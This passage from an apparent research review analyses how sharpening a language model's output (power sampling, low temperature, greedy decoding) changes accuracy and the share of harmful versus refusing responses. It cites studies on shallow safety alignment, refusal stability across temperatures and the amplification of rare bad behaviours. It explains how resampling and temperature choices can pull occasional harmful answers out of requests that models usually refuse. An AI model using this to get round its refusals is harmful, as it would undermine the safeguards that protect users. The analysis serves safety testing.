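The benefit largely disappeared on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.75% with power sampling, 9.58% with standard sampling and 13.33% with greedy decoding. Power sampling's lead over greedy decoding is about an eighth of a problem. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and standard sampling both scored 10.00%, and greedy decoding scored 11.11%. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with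 power sampling than with either alternative on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems.

Power sampling also produced more flawed responses. Across AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% with standard sampling to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a likely failure for a method that favors probable text, because once a passage starts to loop, the next words are easy to predict, so a useless response can have a high log-probability.

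In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Base write most of each solution, but used the GRPO-trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. When they gave the pretrained model the trained model's usual opening word and then used the pretrained model's first choice at such positions, they recovered only about half of the gain. This suggests that a large part of the improvement on these problems came from choices that the pretrained model did not rank first, and sharpening each token's probabilities cannot move those choices into first place.

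### Hazardous knowledge as a kind of correct answer

Questions about hazards have right and wrong answers, as mathematics problems do. If warning labels, safety leaflets and news reports agree on which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, while mistaken accounts differ from one another, a model trained on this text will probably make the right answer the most likely one. Sharpening should then make the model state that answer more reliably, whether or not the fact is dangerous. The warning in Ji and colleagues' impact statement is therefore plausible for well-documented hazards, provided the model is willing to answer.

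The claim that sharpening also amplifies hazardous knowledge remains an inference, because none of these studies of sharpening includes a benchmark of such knowledge. The closest benchmark they use is GPQA, which has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and physics. It is a distant proxy because its questions are not selected for danger, the published scores do not separate the three subjects, and choosing among given options is easier than writing usable instructions.

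The GPQA results are also weaker than those in mathematics. Power sampling added between 4 and 11 points in Karan and Du's tests, compared with 11 to 25 on MATH500. In Talwar and colleagues' tests of Power-SMC, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.6% to 31.9%, its instruction-tuned version stayed level, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct lost a point. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues report 33.3% with ordinary sampling, 36.4% with their sampler and 43.0% with a lower temperature. Each question is worth half a point, and chance alone would move a single run by about three points, so many of these differences are too small to interpret.

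Some of the gain may come from better answer formatting rather than knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but Azizi and colleagues measured 21.7% for ordinary sampling from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that some responses never gave an answer the grading program could read. Sharpening can raise such a score just by making the model finish in the expected format. Huang and colleagues' results in college biology and chemistry are slightly closer to a test of factual knowledge, and they show best-of-50 beating ordinary sampling for all seven instruction-tuned models.

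The parallel should be strongest for short facts that many sources repeat, but these are often the least useful to an attacker because anyone can look them up. A long laboratory procedure is more like an AIME problem. If the model usually gets one critical step wrong, sharpening will tend to make that error more consistent. The same would happen where most of the available text repeats a myth. If developers have removed a subject from the pretraining data, the model may have little accurate knowledge of it to sharpen.

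Mild sharpening could matter more to someone who can try many times. When Talwar and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B towards α = 1.5, it became more likely to solve a MATH500 problem at least once in a large number of attempts. They interpret this as bringing out knowledge the model already had but rarely used. The same could happen with hazardous knowledge, although a person would still need to recognise the correct attempt. Checking a dangerous procedure may require expertise or an experiment, because there is no answer key like the one for a mathematics benchmark.

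### Willingness has no correct answer

The argument that sharpening should improve mathematics doesn't imply that it will make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. Complying and refusing are both coherent ways to continue a conversation, and neither is correct in the way that 4 is the correct answer to 2 + 2. Log-probability measures how typical each response is for that model.

Karan and Du ran one test without correct answers, AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures helpfulness rather than harm. It has 805 general requests, such as for film reviews and recommendations. Another language model, GPT-4-turbo, compares each response with one of its own and picks the better. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B won 7.05% of these comparisons with ordinary sampling, 8.59% with power sampling and 5.29% at low temperature. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the win rates were 14.82%, 17.65% and 18.15%, in the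 same order. Sharpening can thus change a score that depends on a judge's preferences, but the direction can vary with the method, since power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate and low temperature lowered it.

A model must have both the knowledge and the willingness to help accurately with a harmful request. Suppose a safety-trained model complies with 20% of such requests and is accurate in half of those cases, so 10% of requests receive accurate help. If sharpening cuts compliance to 5% and raises accuracy to 70%, that share falls to 3.5%. Now suppose a model with no safety training complies with 90% of requests and is also accurate in half of those cases. If sharpening raises compliance to 95% and accuracy to 70%, the share rises from 45% to 66.5%. A test that measured only compliance would miss the increase in accuracy from 50% to 70% in both models.

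## When sharpening raises the share of harmful responses

If a model assigns 30% of its probability to harmful responses for some prompt, sharpening can raise that share to nearly 100% or cut it to nearly zero. The outcome depends on how the model divides the 30% among individual harmful responses and the other 70% among the rest. For the power distribution, the condition that determines the outcome follows from the definition in a few lines of algebra, but it is not a published theorem about safety.

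### Probability per typical response

We can divide the possible responses to a single prompt into harmful and safe ones. Under the starting model, the harmful responses have total probability $h$ and the safe ones $s = 1 - h$.

We also need to know how many responses share each total. A plain count is useless, because a model gives some minute probability to almost any string of tokens. The effective number of responses solves this problem. It is the number of equally likely responses that would be as spread out as the actual ones. For the set $H$ of harmful responses,

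$$N_H = \left[\sum_{x \in H} \left(\frac{p(x)}{h}\right)^{\alpha}\right]^{-1/(\alpha-1)},$$

and $N_S$ is the same quantity for the safe responses. Ten equally likely harmful responses give $N_H = 10$. If one of the ten takes 91% of the harmful probability and the others take 1% each, $N_H$ is only about 1.1 with α = 4.

The logarithm of the effective number is the Rényi entropy. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, apply it to whole responses and show that Power-SMC already computes everything needed to estimate it. They use one entropy value for all the responses to a mathematics problem, but here we need separate values for harmful and safe responses.

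Rearranging the definition gives the total weight of the harmful responses under the power distribution:

$$\sum_{x \in H} p(x)^\alpha = h^\alpha N_H^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

Dividing this by the matching expression for safe responses gives the odds of harm after sharpening:

$$\frac{\pi_\alpha(H)}{\pi_\alpha(S)} = \left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{N_S}{N_H}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The odds were $h/s$ before sharpening, so sharpening multiplies them by

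$$\left(\frac{h/N_H}{s/N_S}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The harmful share therefore rises exactly when $h/N_H$ is greater than $s/N_S$. Each side is the total probability of one kind of response divided by the effective number of such responses, which is roughly the probability of a typical one. The result depends on how concentrated each total is as well as how large it is, so even a small harmful total can grow if a few responses hold most of it.

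Karan and Du prove the closest published special case, in which one opening leads to a single response and another leads to $N$ equally likely responses. The power distribution gives the first opening more probability than the second if the single response's original probability exceeds the second opening's total divided by $N^{1-1/\alpha}$. When $N = 16$ and $\alpha = 4$, the divisor is 8, so the single response needs just over an eighth of the other responses' combined probability. Karan and Du present this as an advantage for reasoning, but the same algebra applies if the single response is harmful, such as an insult.

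### A stock insult and a varied scam

Suppose a pretrained model is continuing a forum thread in which someone has admitted to supporting an unpopular football club. One stock insult has probability 20%, and sixteen civil replies have probability 5% each. Now suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message that tricks people into giving away their bank details. Sixty different scam messages have probability 1% each, and four stock refusals have probability 10% each. In both invented examples, all the harmful responses start with the same token, and all the harmless ones start with a different token.

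| Share of harmful responses | Insult example | Scam example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 60% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 94% | 0.15% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 0.4% | 83.5% |

In the insult example, the power distribution gives the insult a weight of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and the civil replies a combined weight of 16 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0001, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the insult. In the scam example, the refusals get a combined weight of 4 × 0.1⁴, almost 700 times the scams' combined weight of 60 × 0.01⁴.

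Temperature has the opposite effect because it sharpens the total probability behind each first token, as with openings *a* and *b* earlier. The odds of harm at temperature $1/\alpha$ are therefore $(h/s)^\alpha$. The power distribution multiplies these odds by $(N_S/N_H)^{\alpha-1}$. In the insult example, this factor is 16³ = 4,096, which outweighs the factor of 1/256 from the totals. In the scam example, it is about 1/3,400, which outweighs the factor of about 5 from the totals. If the two effective numbers are equal, the methods give the same odds, and the kind of response with more than half of the probability gains share.

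The temperature results depend on how the responses branch. If the insult and the sixteen civil replies all began with different tokens, the first token would determine the whole reply. Sampling at temperature 1/4 would then produce the insult 94% of the time, as the power distribution does.

The insult example has the same structure as the reasoning problems that motivate *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), which trains models towards the power distribution, except that the most probable single answer is the insult rather than a correct solution.

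The harmful share also depends on how varied the refusals are. If the chatbot divided its 40% chance of refusing among forty refusals at 1% each, each refusal would be as probable as a typical scam, and the power distribution would leave the harmful share at 60%, instead of reducing it to 0.15% as it did with four stock refusals. A developer who trained a chatbot to vary its refusals, perhaps to make them sound less mechanical, could remove this protection without changing how often the chatbot refuses under ordinary sampling.

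### Different values of α can have opposite effects

The effective numbers depend on α, so mild and strong sharpening of the same model can change the harmful share in opposite directions. In another invented example, harmful responses have a total probability of 40%. One of them has 10%, and 3,000 others split the remaining 30% equally. Twelve safe responses have 5% each. The harmful share falls from 40% to 21% with α = 1.5, returns to 40% with α = 3, and reaches 57% with α = 4.

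Mild sharpening, with α only slightly above 1, raises the share of harmful responses if their average log-probability is higher than that of safe ones. That average covers all the harmful responses, most of which are individually very improbable. Developers could check this with ordinary samples by labelling each response and comparing the average log-probabilities of the two groups. At very large α, only the most probable harmful response and the most probable safe one matter, and ordinary samples may not include them.

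A safety test at one value of α could therefore miss a reversal at another. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) plots accuracy on MATH500 at α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Measuring the share of harmful responses at the same values could reveal reversals, provided the sampler's output actually changes with α.

The size of the change also varies between prompts. If a typical harmful response is 1.5 times as probable as a typical safe one, α = 4 multiplies the odds of harm by about 3.4. If it is 100 times as probable, the odds increase a million times. Yang and colleagues, who call this dose mismatch, show that for α slightly above 1, the distance between the original and sharpened distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

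$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}[\log p(x)],$$

where the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt.

An average over many prompts can hide how sharpening affects individual prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully half the time to each of 100 prompts. If sharpening makes a harmful response almost certain on 50 of them and almost impossible on the other 50, the average rate is still about 50%. But someone who tries several prompts and keeps the ones that produce harmful responses would now get such responses almost every time, instead of half the time.

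### One strong wrong answer against many moderate right ones

Nobody has published separate effective numbers for harmful and safe responses, but the vote experiments by Yang and colleagues offer a parallel. The solutions that reach the same final answer form a class, as harmful responses do. A correct answer with many possible solutions resembles the civil replies, and a wrong answer with one very probable solution resembles the insult. Yang and colleagues use the term "coverage mismatch" for the damage this difference does to a vote.

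They drew eight ordinary responses to each problem from each of three models, weighted each response by $p(x)^{3}$, and added up the weights behind each final answer. This weighting corresponds to α = 4 because ordinary sampling already supplies one factor of $p(x)$. The weighted vote did worse than a plain vote over the same responses in all six tests on competition mathematics and university physics. The largest drop was on mathematics, where a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. Two of the three models improved on a programming benchmark.

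In the most closely analysed setting, the correct answer's share of the weight rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but its 13.2-point lead over the strongest wrong answer became a 7.2-point deficit. If these figures are averages, the strongest wrong answer's share rose from about 30% to about 54%.

In the same figures, the correct answer and the strongest wrong answer together hold a reported 100% of the weight after weighting. Cubing the probabilities probably gave nearly all the weight in each pool of eight to the most probable response. The experiment may therefore show the effect of picking the most probable of eight responses more than the effect of the full power distribution. Yang and colleagues found that weighting and repeated sampling choose the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions, but both methods used candidates from Power-SMC in that check, not ordinary responses.

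Coverage alone also can't explain the Nemotron result, because the weighted vote scored 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single ordinary response. More probable responses must have been worse on average in that setting. In seven of the nine settings, however, the weighted vote beat a single ordinary response. That comparison mostly favours sharpening, and it matters more to a chatbot user who sees one reply than the comparison with a vote.

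### Rare responses that become the most probable

A model's most probable response can still be extremely rare. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that this response can be a bad one even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, in which case a good abstract is the most probable only if the fraction of bad examples is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Above that threshold, a perfect search for the most probable text would always return a bad abstract, even if bad examples were so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never produce one.

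Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Stock insults in web text could have the same effect. Suppose that after a certain kind of message, a widely copied insult has a probability of one in a thousand, and a million equally likely civil replies share the remaining probability. The power distribution would produce the insult about 3% of the time with α = 1.5, half the time with α = 2, and almost always with α = 4.

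Harmful text that takes endless different forms would fade instead. Yoshida and colleagues describe a parallel case in which each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A typical story then has ten mistakes, but the most probable story has none, because the mistakes can fall in so many places and take so many forms. (They put the chance of an error-free story at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The argument still holds.)

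They also searched for the exact mode, or most probable response, of real models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. For the pretrained LLaMA-7B, the mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. Other modes repeated the prompt or part of it. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, as we would expect if the empty response is the most probable one when there are many good answers.

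Yoshida and colleagues did not use harmful requests. If the pattern holds for those too, a very strongly sharpened pretrained model would often return an empty response, which a judge would mark as harmless. The harmful-response rate would fall, but the model would also become less useful for every other kind of request. A safety test of sharpening should therefore also count empty and repetitive responses, and include some ordinary requests for comparison.

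### Short refusals and short abuse

Sharpening pulls output towards short text, and an empty response is the extreme case. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports that log-probability fell with length on every task it measured with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was close to −1 on one of these tasks, a set of ambiguous questions about databases.

Longer responses also involve more choices, and the effective number of possible responses multiplies with each token. Suppose a model has an effective 1.1 options at every token. There are then effectively about 2.6 possible ten-token refusals and about 190 million possible 200-token sets of instructions. Even if the model refuses only one request in a thousand, a typical refusal is about 73,000 times as probable as a typical set of instructions. The power distribution with α = 4 would make a refusal almost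 certain.

Power-SMC's weights show the same effect. Azizi and colleagues show that the weights fall as the Rényi entropy of the next-token choices adds up, so a refusal whose wording is nearly fixed after "I'm sorry" loses little weight, while a long set of instructions loses much more.

The pull towards short text does not depend on whether the text is safe, and neither does the rest of the formula. If the model ever refuses harmless questions, sharpening would also replace a long, helpful answer with a brief refusal. It would likewise favour a short harmful response, such as a three-word insult, over a patient paragraph. The pull may be stronger in pretrained models. Talwar and colleagues argue that chat training teaches a model how long responses should be, and that this helps prevent the collapse they saw in a pretrained model.

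*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to maximise the log-probability of its responses under the original model, which amounts to training towards the mode. When the model could choose when to stop, continued training cut its MATH500 score from 63.5% at the best checkpoint to 19.6% at the end. When training used a fixed length and left the end marker out of the calculation, the score fell only from 63.1% to 60.0%.

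*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* tested the fixed length only on mathematics. Fixing the length of responses to harmful requests could remove a short refusal's advantage over long instructions, so a change that makes sharpening better for reasoning might also make it less safe.

### Mixed responses and imperfect samplers

Real responses don't divide cleanly into harmful and safe. A model may apologise and then supply half of what the user asked for, or write a scam message with a warning attached. Both the totals and the effective numbers depend on where a judge draws the line. An opening such as "I'm sorry" may also lead to compliance. Temperature then sharpens the choice between refusing and complying at a later token, and the simple formula for temperature no longer applies.

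"Safe" here also includes nonsense. Suppose a pretrained model produces harmful text 20% of the time, refusals 30% and varied nonsense 50%, and each harmful response is as probable as each refusal. Power sampling removes nearly all the nonsense, so the harmful share roughly doubles, to about 40%, even though the ratio of harmful responses to refusals has not changed.

Samplers that approximate the power distribution can give considerably different results from it. In the insult example, the power distribution would produce the insult 94% of the time, but drafts at temperature 1/4 produce it only 0.4% of the time. Power-SMC with 64 candidates would draft at least one insult in about 22% of runs, and would then almost always return it. Metropolis–Hastings with one draft and ten complete rewrites would return the insult about 4% of the time. In the scam example, 16.5% of low-temperature drafts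 are refusals, so Power-SMC would nearly always draft at least one, and its rate of scams would be very close to the correct 0.15%. Metropolis–Hastings would still return a scam about 14% of the time.

These calculations leave out the gradual increase in α that Azizi and colleagues use. Their method starts with ordinary sampling, which would produce about 13 insults among the 64 candidates in the insult example. A better approximation to the power distribution would then mean more harmful output. For long responses, the samplers may not produce the predicted shift towards short refusals, since Karan and Du's sampled solutions were longer than ordinary ones.

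Training towards the power distribution does not guarantee a particular strength of sharpening either. In *Sharpen Without Search*, the trained model's effective exponent ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on one coefficient in the training objective. In the example where harm fell at α = 1.5 but rose at α = 4, an exponent in this range would make the model less harmful.

The number of candidates probably matters most when responses are varied. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues divided the MATH500 problems into thirds by estimated Rényi entropy and increased Power-SMC's candidates from 8 to 64. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on the third with the most varied responses and fell by 1.2 points on the third with the least varied. Repeated runs with two models showed a similar but smaller difference. If the same pattern holds for harmful requests, a harmful-response rate measured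 with 8 candidates could change with 64, even at the same α.

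## What temperature does to refusals and harmful answers in safety-trained models

Temperature is easier to test than power sampling, and several researchers have measured how safety-trained models respond to harmful requests at different temperatures. Some used temperatures above 1, which flatten the distribution, but their results are still relevant to sharpening because if a higher temperature makes refusals less common, a lower one should make them more common. The evidence mostly supports this for requests that a model usually refuses. For requests that it usually answers, a lower temperature should make refusals even rarer, but there is less evidence for this.

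### Average rates, consistency and repeated attempts

Suppose a model responds harmfully 5% of the time across 100 harmful requests. It may always comply with the same five requests and always refuse the other 95, or it may have a 5% chance of complying with each one. If someone sends every request ten times, the model responds harmfully to only five requests in the first case, but responds harmfully at least once to about 40 in the second.

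Changing the temperature can therefore make a model less consistent, and more likely to give at least one harmful response in many attempts, while hardly changing the average. Large safety tests have often measured only the average. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sent 440 unsafe instructions to each of 56 models and collected one response to each, mostly at temperature 0.7. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10% of the instructions, and eight models complied with more than half. Xie and colleagues warned that tests at one fixed temperature may not fully capture how safe a model is.

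### Stock openings and the first few tokens

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

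Qi and colleagues also compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to how developers train models. People rarely write training examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has little chance to penalise the rest of a harmful answer.

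Even without safety training, a pretrained model can complete a refusal that has been started for it. When Qi and colleagues started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful-response rate of the pretrained Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful responses just by making such openings likely.

Newer models also have stock openings. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in one test set under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Across seven models, only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals opened as if the model were going to comply. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state, before the first word, whether it would refuse. Given a refused request and an answered one, it gave the refused request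 the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Refusals are more sensitive to temperature when they share an opening and compliant responses don't. In an invented example, a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among five compliant openings, such as "Sure" and "Here". If the opening determines whether the model complies, it refuses 50% of the time at temperature 1, 83% at temperature 1/2, and 31% at temperature 2. If all the compliant responses shared one opening, the model would refuse half the time at every temperature.

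Stock openings such as "I cannot" are weaker evidence about the power distribution, because it depends on complete responses. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. If the explanation after "I cannot" varies a lot, then under the odds formula, sharpening favours such refusals much less than one-sentence apologies.

### How many refusals survive a high temperature

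Howard and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts from three public collections, 1,300 that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. For each prompt, they recorded each model's greedy response and ten sampled responses at each of the temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. They used the vote of three classifier models to label whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. On a sample of 50 responses, the refusal labels matched the majority of three human judges 45 times. In the other five cases, the classifiers counted a response as a refusal and the human majority did not, so the refusal rates may be slightly too high.

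When a model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, a response sampled at temperature 2 was also a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused greedily, at least one of ten samples at temperature 2 was a coherent response that did not refuse.

The refusal rates in this table combine the three collections and cover only the 1,300 harmful requests. The last two columns cover every prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding. About one in nine of those prompts was harmless, so a non-refusal was not always harmful.

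| Model | Refusal rate, greedy | Refusal rate, temperature 2 | At least one non-refusal in ten, temperature 1 | At least one non-refusal in ten, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 75.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% | 85.0% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.6% | 80.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
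| Gemma-4-12B | 79.2% | 78.3% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 76.0% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Every model's average refusal rate was lower at temperature 2 than under greedy decoding, but only by about 1 to 9 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop, partly because of incoherent text, which made up up to 7% of its responses in one group of prompts. The chance of at least one non-refusal in ten responses changed much more, roughly doubling between temperatures 1 and 2 for five of the models and rising about fivefold for Llama-3.1-8B.

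Most of the non-refusals came from a minority of prompts. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at temperature 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every request had the same 6.2% chance, about 47% of them would produce at least one non-refusal in ten attempts. Only 25% did, so the model must have had a nearly even chance of not refusing some requests and a very low chance for others.

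A higher temperature also changed the wording of refusals. Qwen2.5-7B used a stock opening in 75.8% of its refusals of these requests at temperature 1, but in 51.1% at temperature 2. The rest included more indirect refusals, such as a statement that the act is illegal. Lowering the temperature should make refusals more uniform as well as more frequent.

These figures may understate what temperature does by itself, because the samplers also excluded the least likely tokens at every step. Excluding them keeps the text readable. With Llama-3.1-8B's default setting, which excludes fewer tokens, 99.97% of responses at temperature 2 were incoherent. But excluding unlikely tokens probably also blocks some of the rare openings that lead the model to comply.

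### Requests that the model does not refuse

Tracking only the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding gives a one-sided picture, because sampling can only reduce the number of refusals among them. Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples for these prompts were harmful, depending on the model.

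They do not report separately on prompts whose greedy answer is itself harmful, although sharpening should do the most damage there. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough calculation for a similar group, the harmful requests that the model did not refuse under greedy decoding. It refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful requests, which leaves 281 in this group. At temperature 2, it refused an average of about 984 requests, including about 943 that it had also refused under greedy decoding. The other 41 or so came from the group of 281, so the model refused about 15% of that group at temperature 2.

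Going from temperature 2 to greedy decoding thus restored about 76 refusals and removed about 41. We would expect this if sharpening strengthens whichever kind of response is already more likely. Greedy decoding was safer overall only because the model refused most of the harmful requests in the test. The calculation doesn't measure how many of the 281 greedy responses were harmful, since a model can answer a harmful request with general or useless advice.

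In one case, refusals instead increased with temperature. On the harmful requests in XSTest, a collection designed to detect excessive refusal, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% at temperature 2.

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which keeps the benefit of greedy decoding without its drawback. The system first generates a response greedily and compares its opening with a list of known refusal openings. If the response keeps matching, the user receives it. If it stops matching, usually within a few tokens, the system discards it and samples a new response at the high temperature. The method therefore sharpens the distribution completely when the greedy response is a recognisable refusal and not at all otherwise.

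The gate raised the share of greedy refusals that persisted at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added only about 2% to 4% to the typical waiting time for prompts that the model did not refuse. The share of greedily refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. But the gate cannot help when the model answers a harmful request greedily. It also makes mistaken refusals of harmless requests permanent, and the rate at which the models answered harmless prompts fell by up to 8.1 percentage points.

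### Consistency at ordinary temperatures

Few chatbots run at temperature 2. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) covers temperatures from 0 to 1, and those below 1 sharpen a model's output distribution. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and collected five responses per request from each model at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

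On average, the five responses to a request received different labels 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. This flip rate rose the most for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.1% to 23.6%.

Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but flips can still occur at temperature 0 because small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic can change which token ranks highest. Llama-3.1-8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge also caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 flips at temperature 0 by giving different labels to identical text.

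Most of the flips did not involve full compliance. The label changed across the 20 responses to a request in 24.9% of cases, but in only 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. The models complied fully at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or about 13%. Most of these combinations also produced at least one response that fell short of full compliance, so a test with one response per request could have either found full compliance or missed it.

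The instability was greatest for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. For 89.3% of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, fewer than 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 20 responses agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was this unstable.

Although responses were less consistent at temperature 1, Larsen reports that full compliance with harmful requests was least common there, at 3.0%, and suggests that incoherent responses may be the reason. The 3.0% figure needs some caution because Larsen's other figures imply an average of about 6% across the four temperatures, which would make it a steep drop. Incoherence is also a doubtful explanation. At temperature 1, Howard and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to harmful requests it had refused under greedy decoding were incoherent or unclassifiable, although their sampler excluded unlikely tokens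 and Larsen's did not. It remains uncertain whether average compliance rises or falls between temperatures 0 and 1, but the loss of consistency is well supported.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. A higher temperature can therefore change hundreds of tokens before the answer begins, and the opening words may matter less. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models and judged both the working and the answer. On one set of harmful requests, 22.4% of the responses from the DeepSeek-R1 family had unsafe working followed by a safe answer. A test that checked only the answer for a refusal would have counted these responses as safe.

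Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature for two of the smaller models, R1-7B and R1-8B, and both became less safe as it rose. For R1-7B, the share of requests for which all five responses were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature increased to 1.2.

This is a little surprising, because if most of a model's responses to a request are unsafe, a higher temperature should make safe ones more common, as it seems to have done for the requests that Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse. One possible explanation is that a long chain of working gives the model many chances to produce harmful material, and a single unsafe passage may be enough for the judge to mark the response as unsafe. Jiang and colleagues did find that unsafe responses tended to be longer. R1-7B and R1-8B are also borderline cases of safety-trained models, because DeepSeek built them by training pretrained models, not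 chat models, on reasoning text.

The same study reports greedy and sampled results for all 12 models. Sampled responses were safe more often in 16 of 24 comparisons. The greedy tests used 310 and 250 requests, while the sampled tests used subsets of only 60 and 50, so this does not show that sampling is safer. Still, the results give no sign that greedy decoding protects reasoning models in general.

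### What low-temperature tests miss

A greedy test shows only one response to each request, so it is a poor guide to how the model behaves at a higher temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time, and each kind of response has a single opening. At temperature 1/2, compliance falls to about 0.01%. A thousand responses would include about ten that comply at temperature 1, but most likely none at temperature 1/2. A developer who tested the model at temperature 1/2 and released it at temperature 1 would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

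Testing at the temperature used in practice removes this error, but a few responses per request are not enough to find rare failures. Larsen found that one response from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1 matched the majority of five responses 90.3% of the time, and three responses matched it 94.8% of the time. A few responses are therefore usually enough to find the model's usual behaviour, but a tester would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

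Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to find such behaviour with far fewer attempts. The method, from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares a model before and after some stage of training and exaggerates the difference. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. If $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are a token's scores before and after the training, the amplified score is

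$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + c\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad c > 0.$$

In terms of probabilities, this is equivalent to

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{c}.$$

The method therefore boosts tokens that training made more likely, even if they are still rare, whereas sharpening boosts tokens that are already likely, regardless of how training changed their probability. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful opening from 0.01% to 1%, and a refusal is the only alternative. With $c = 1$, amplification raises the probability of the harmful opening to about 50%, while sampling at temperature 1/2 lowers it to about 0.01%.

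Goodfire trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked them about an unrelated marital problem. When 5% of the training advice was bad, about 1 response in 10,000 was harmful, compared with about 1 in 30 with amplification at $c = 0.3$. Both figures are for temperature 0.7, a mild sharpening that may have made harmful responses rarer than at temperature 1.

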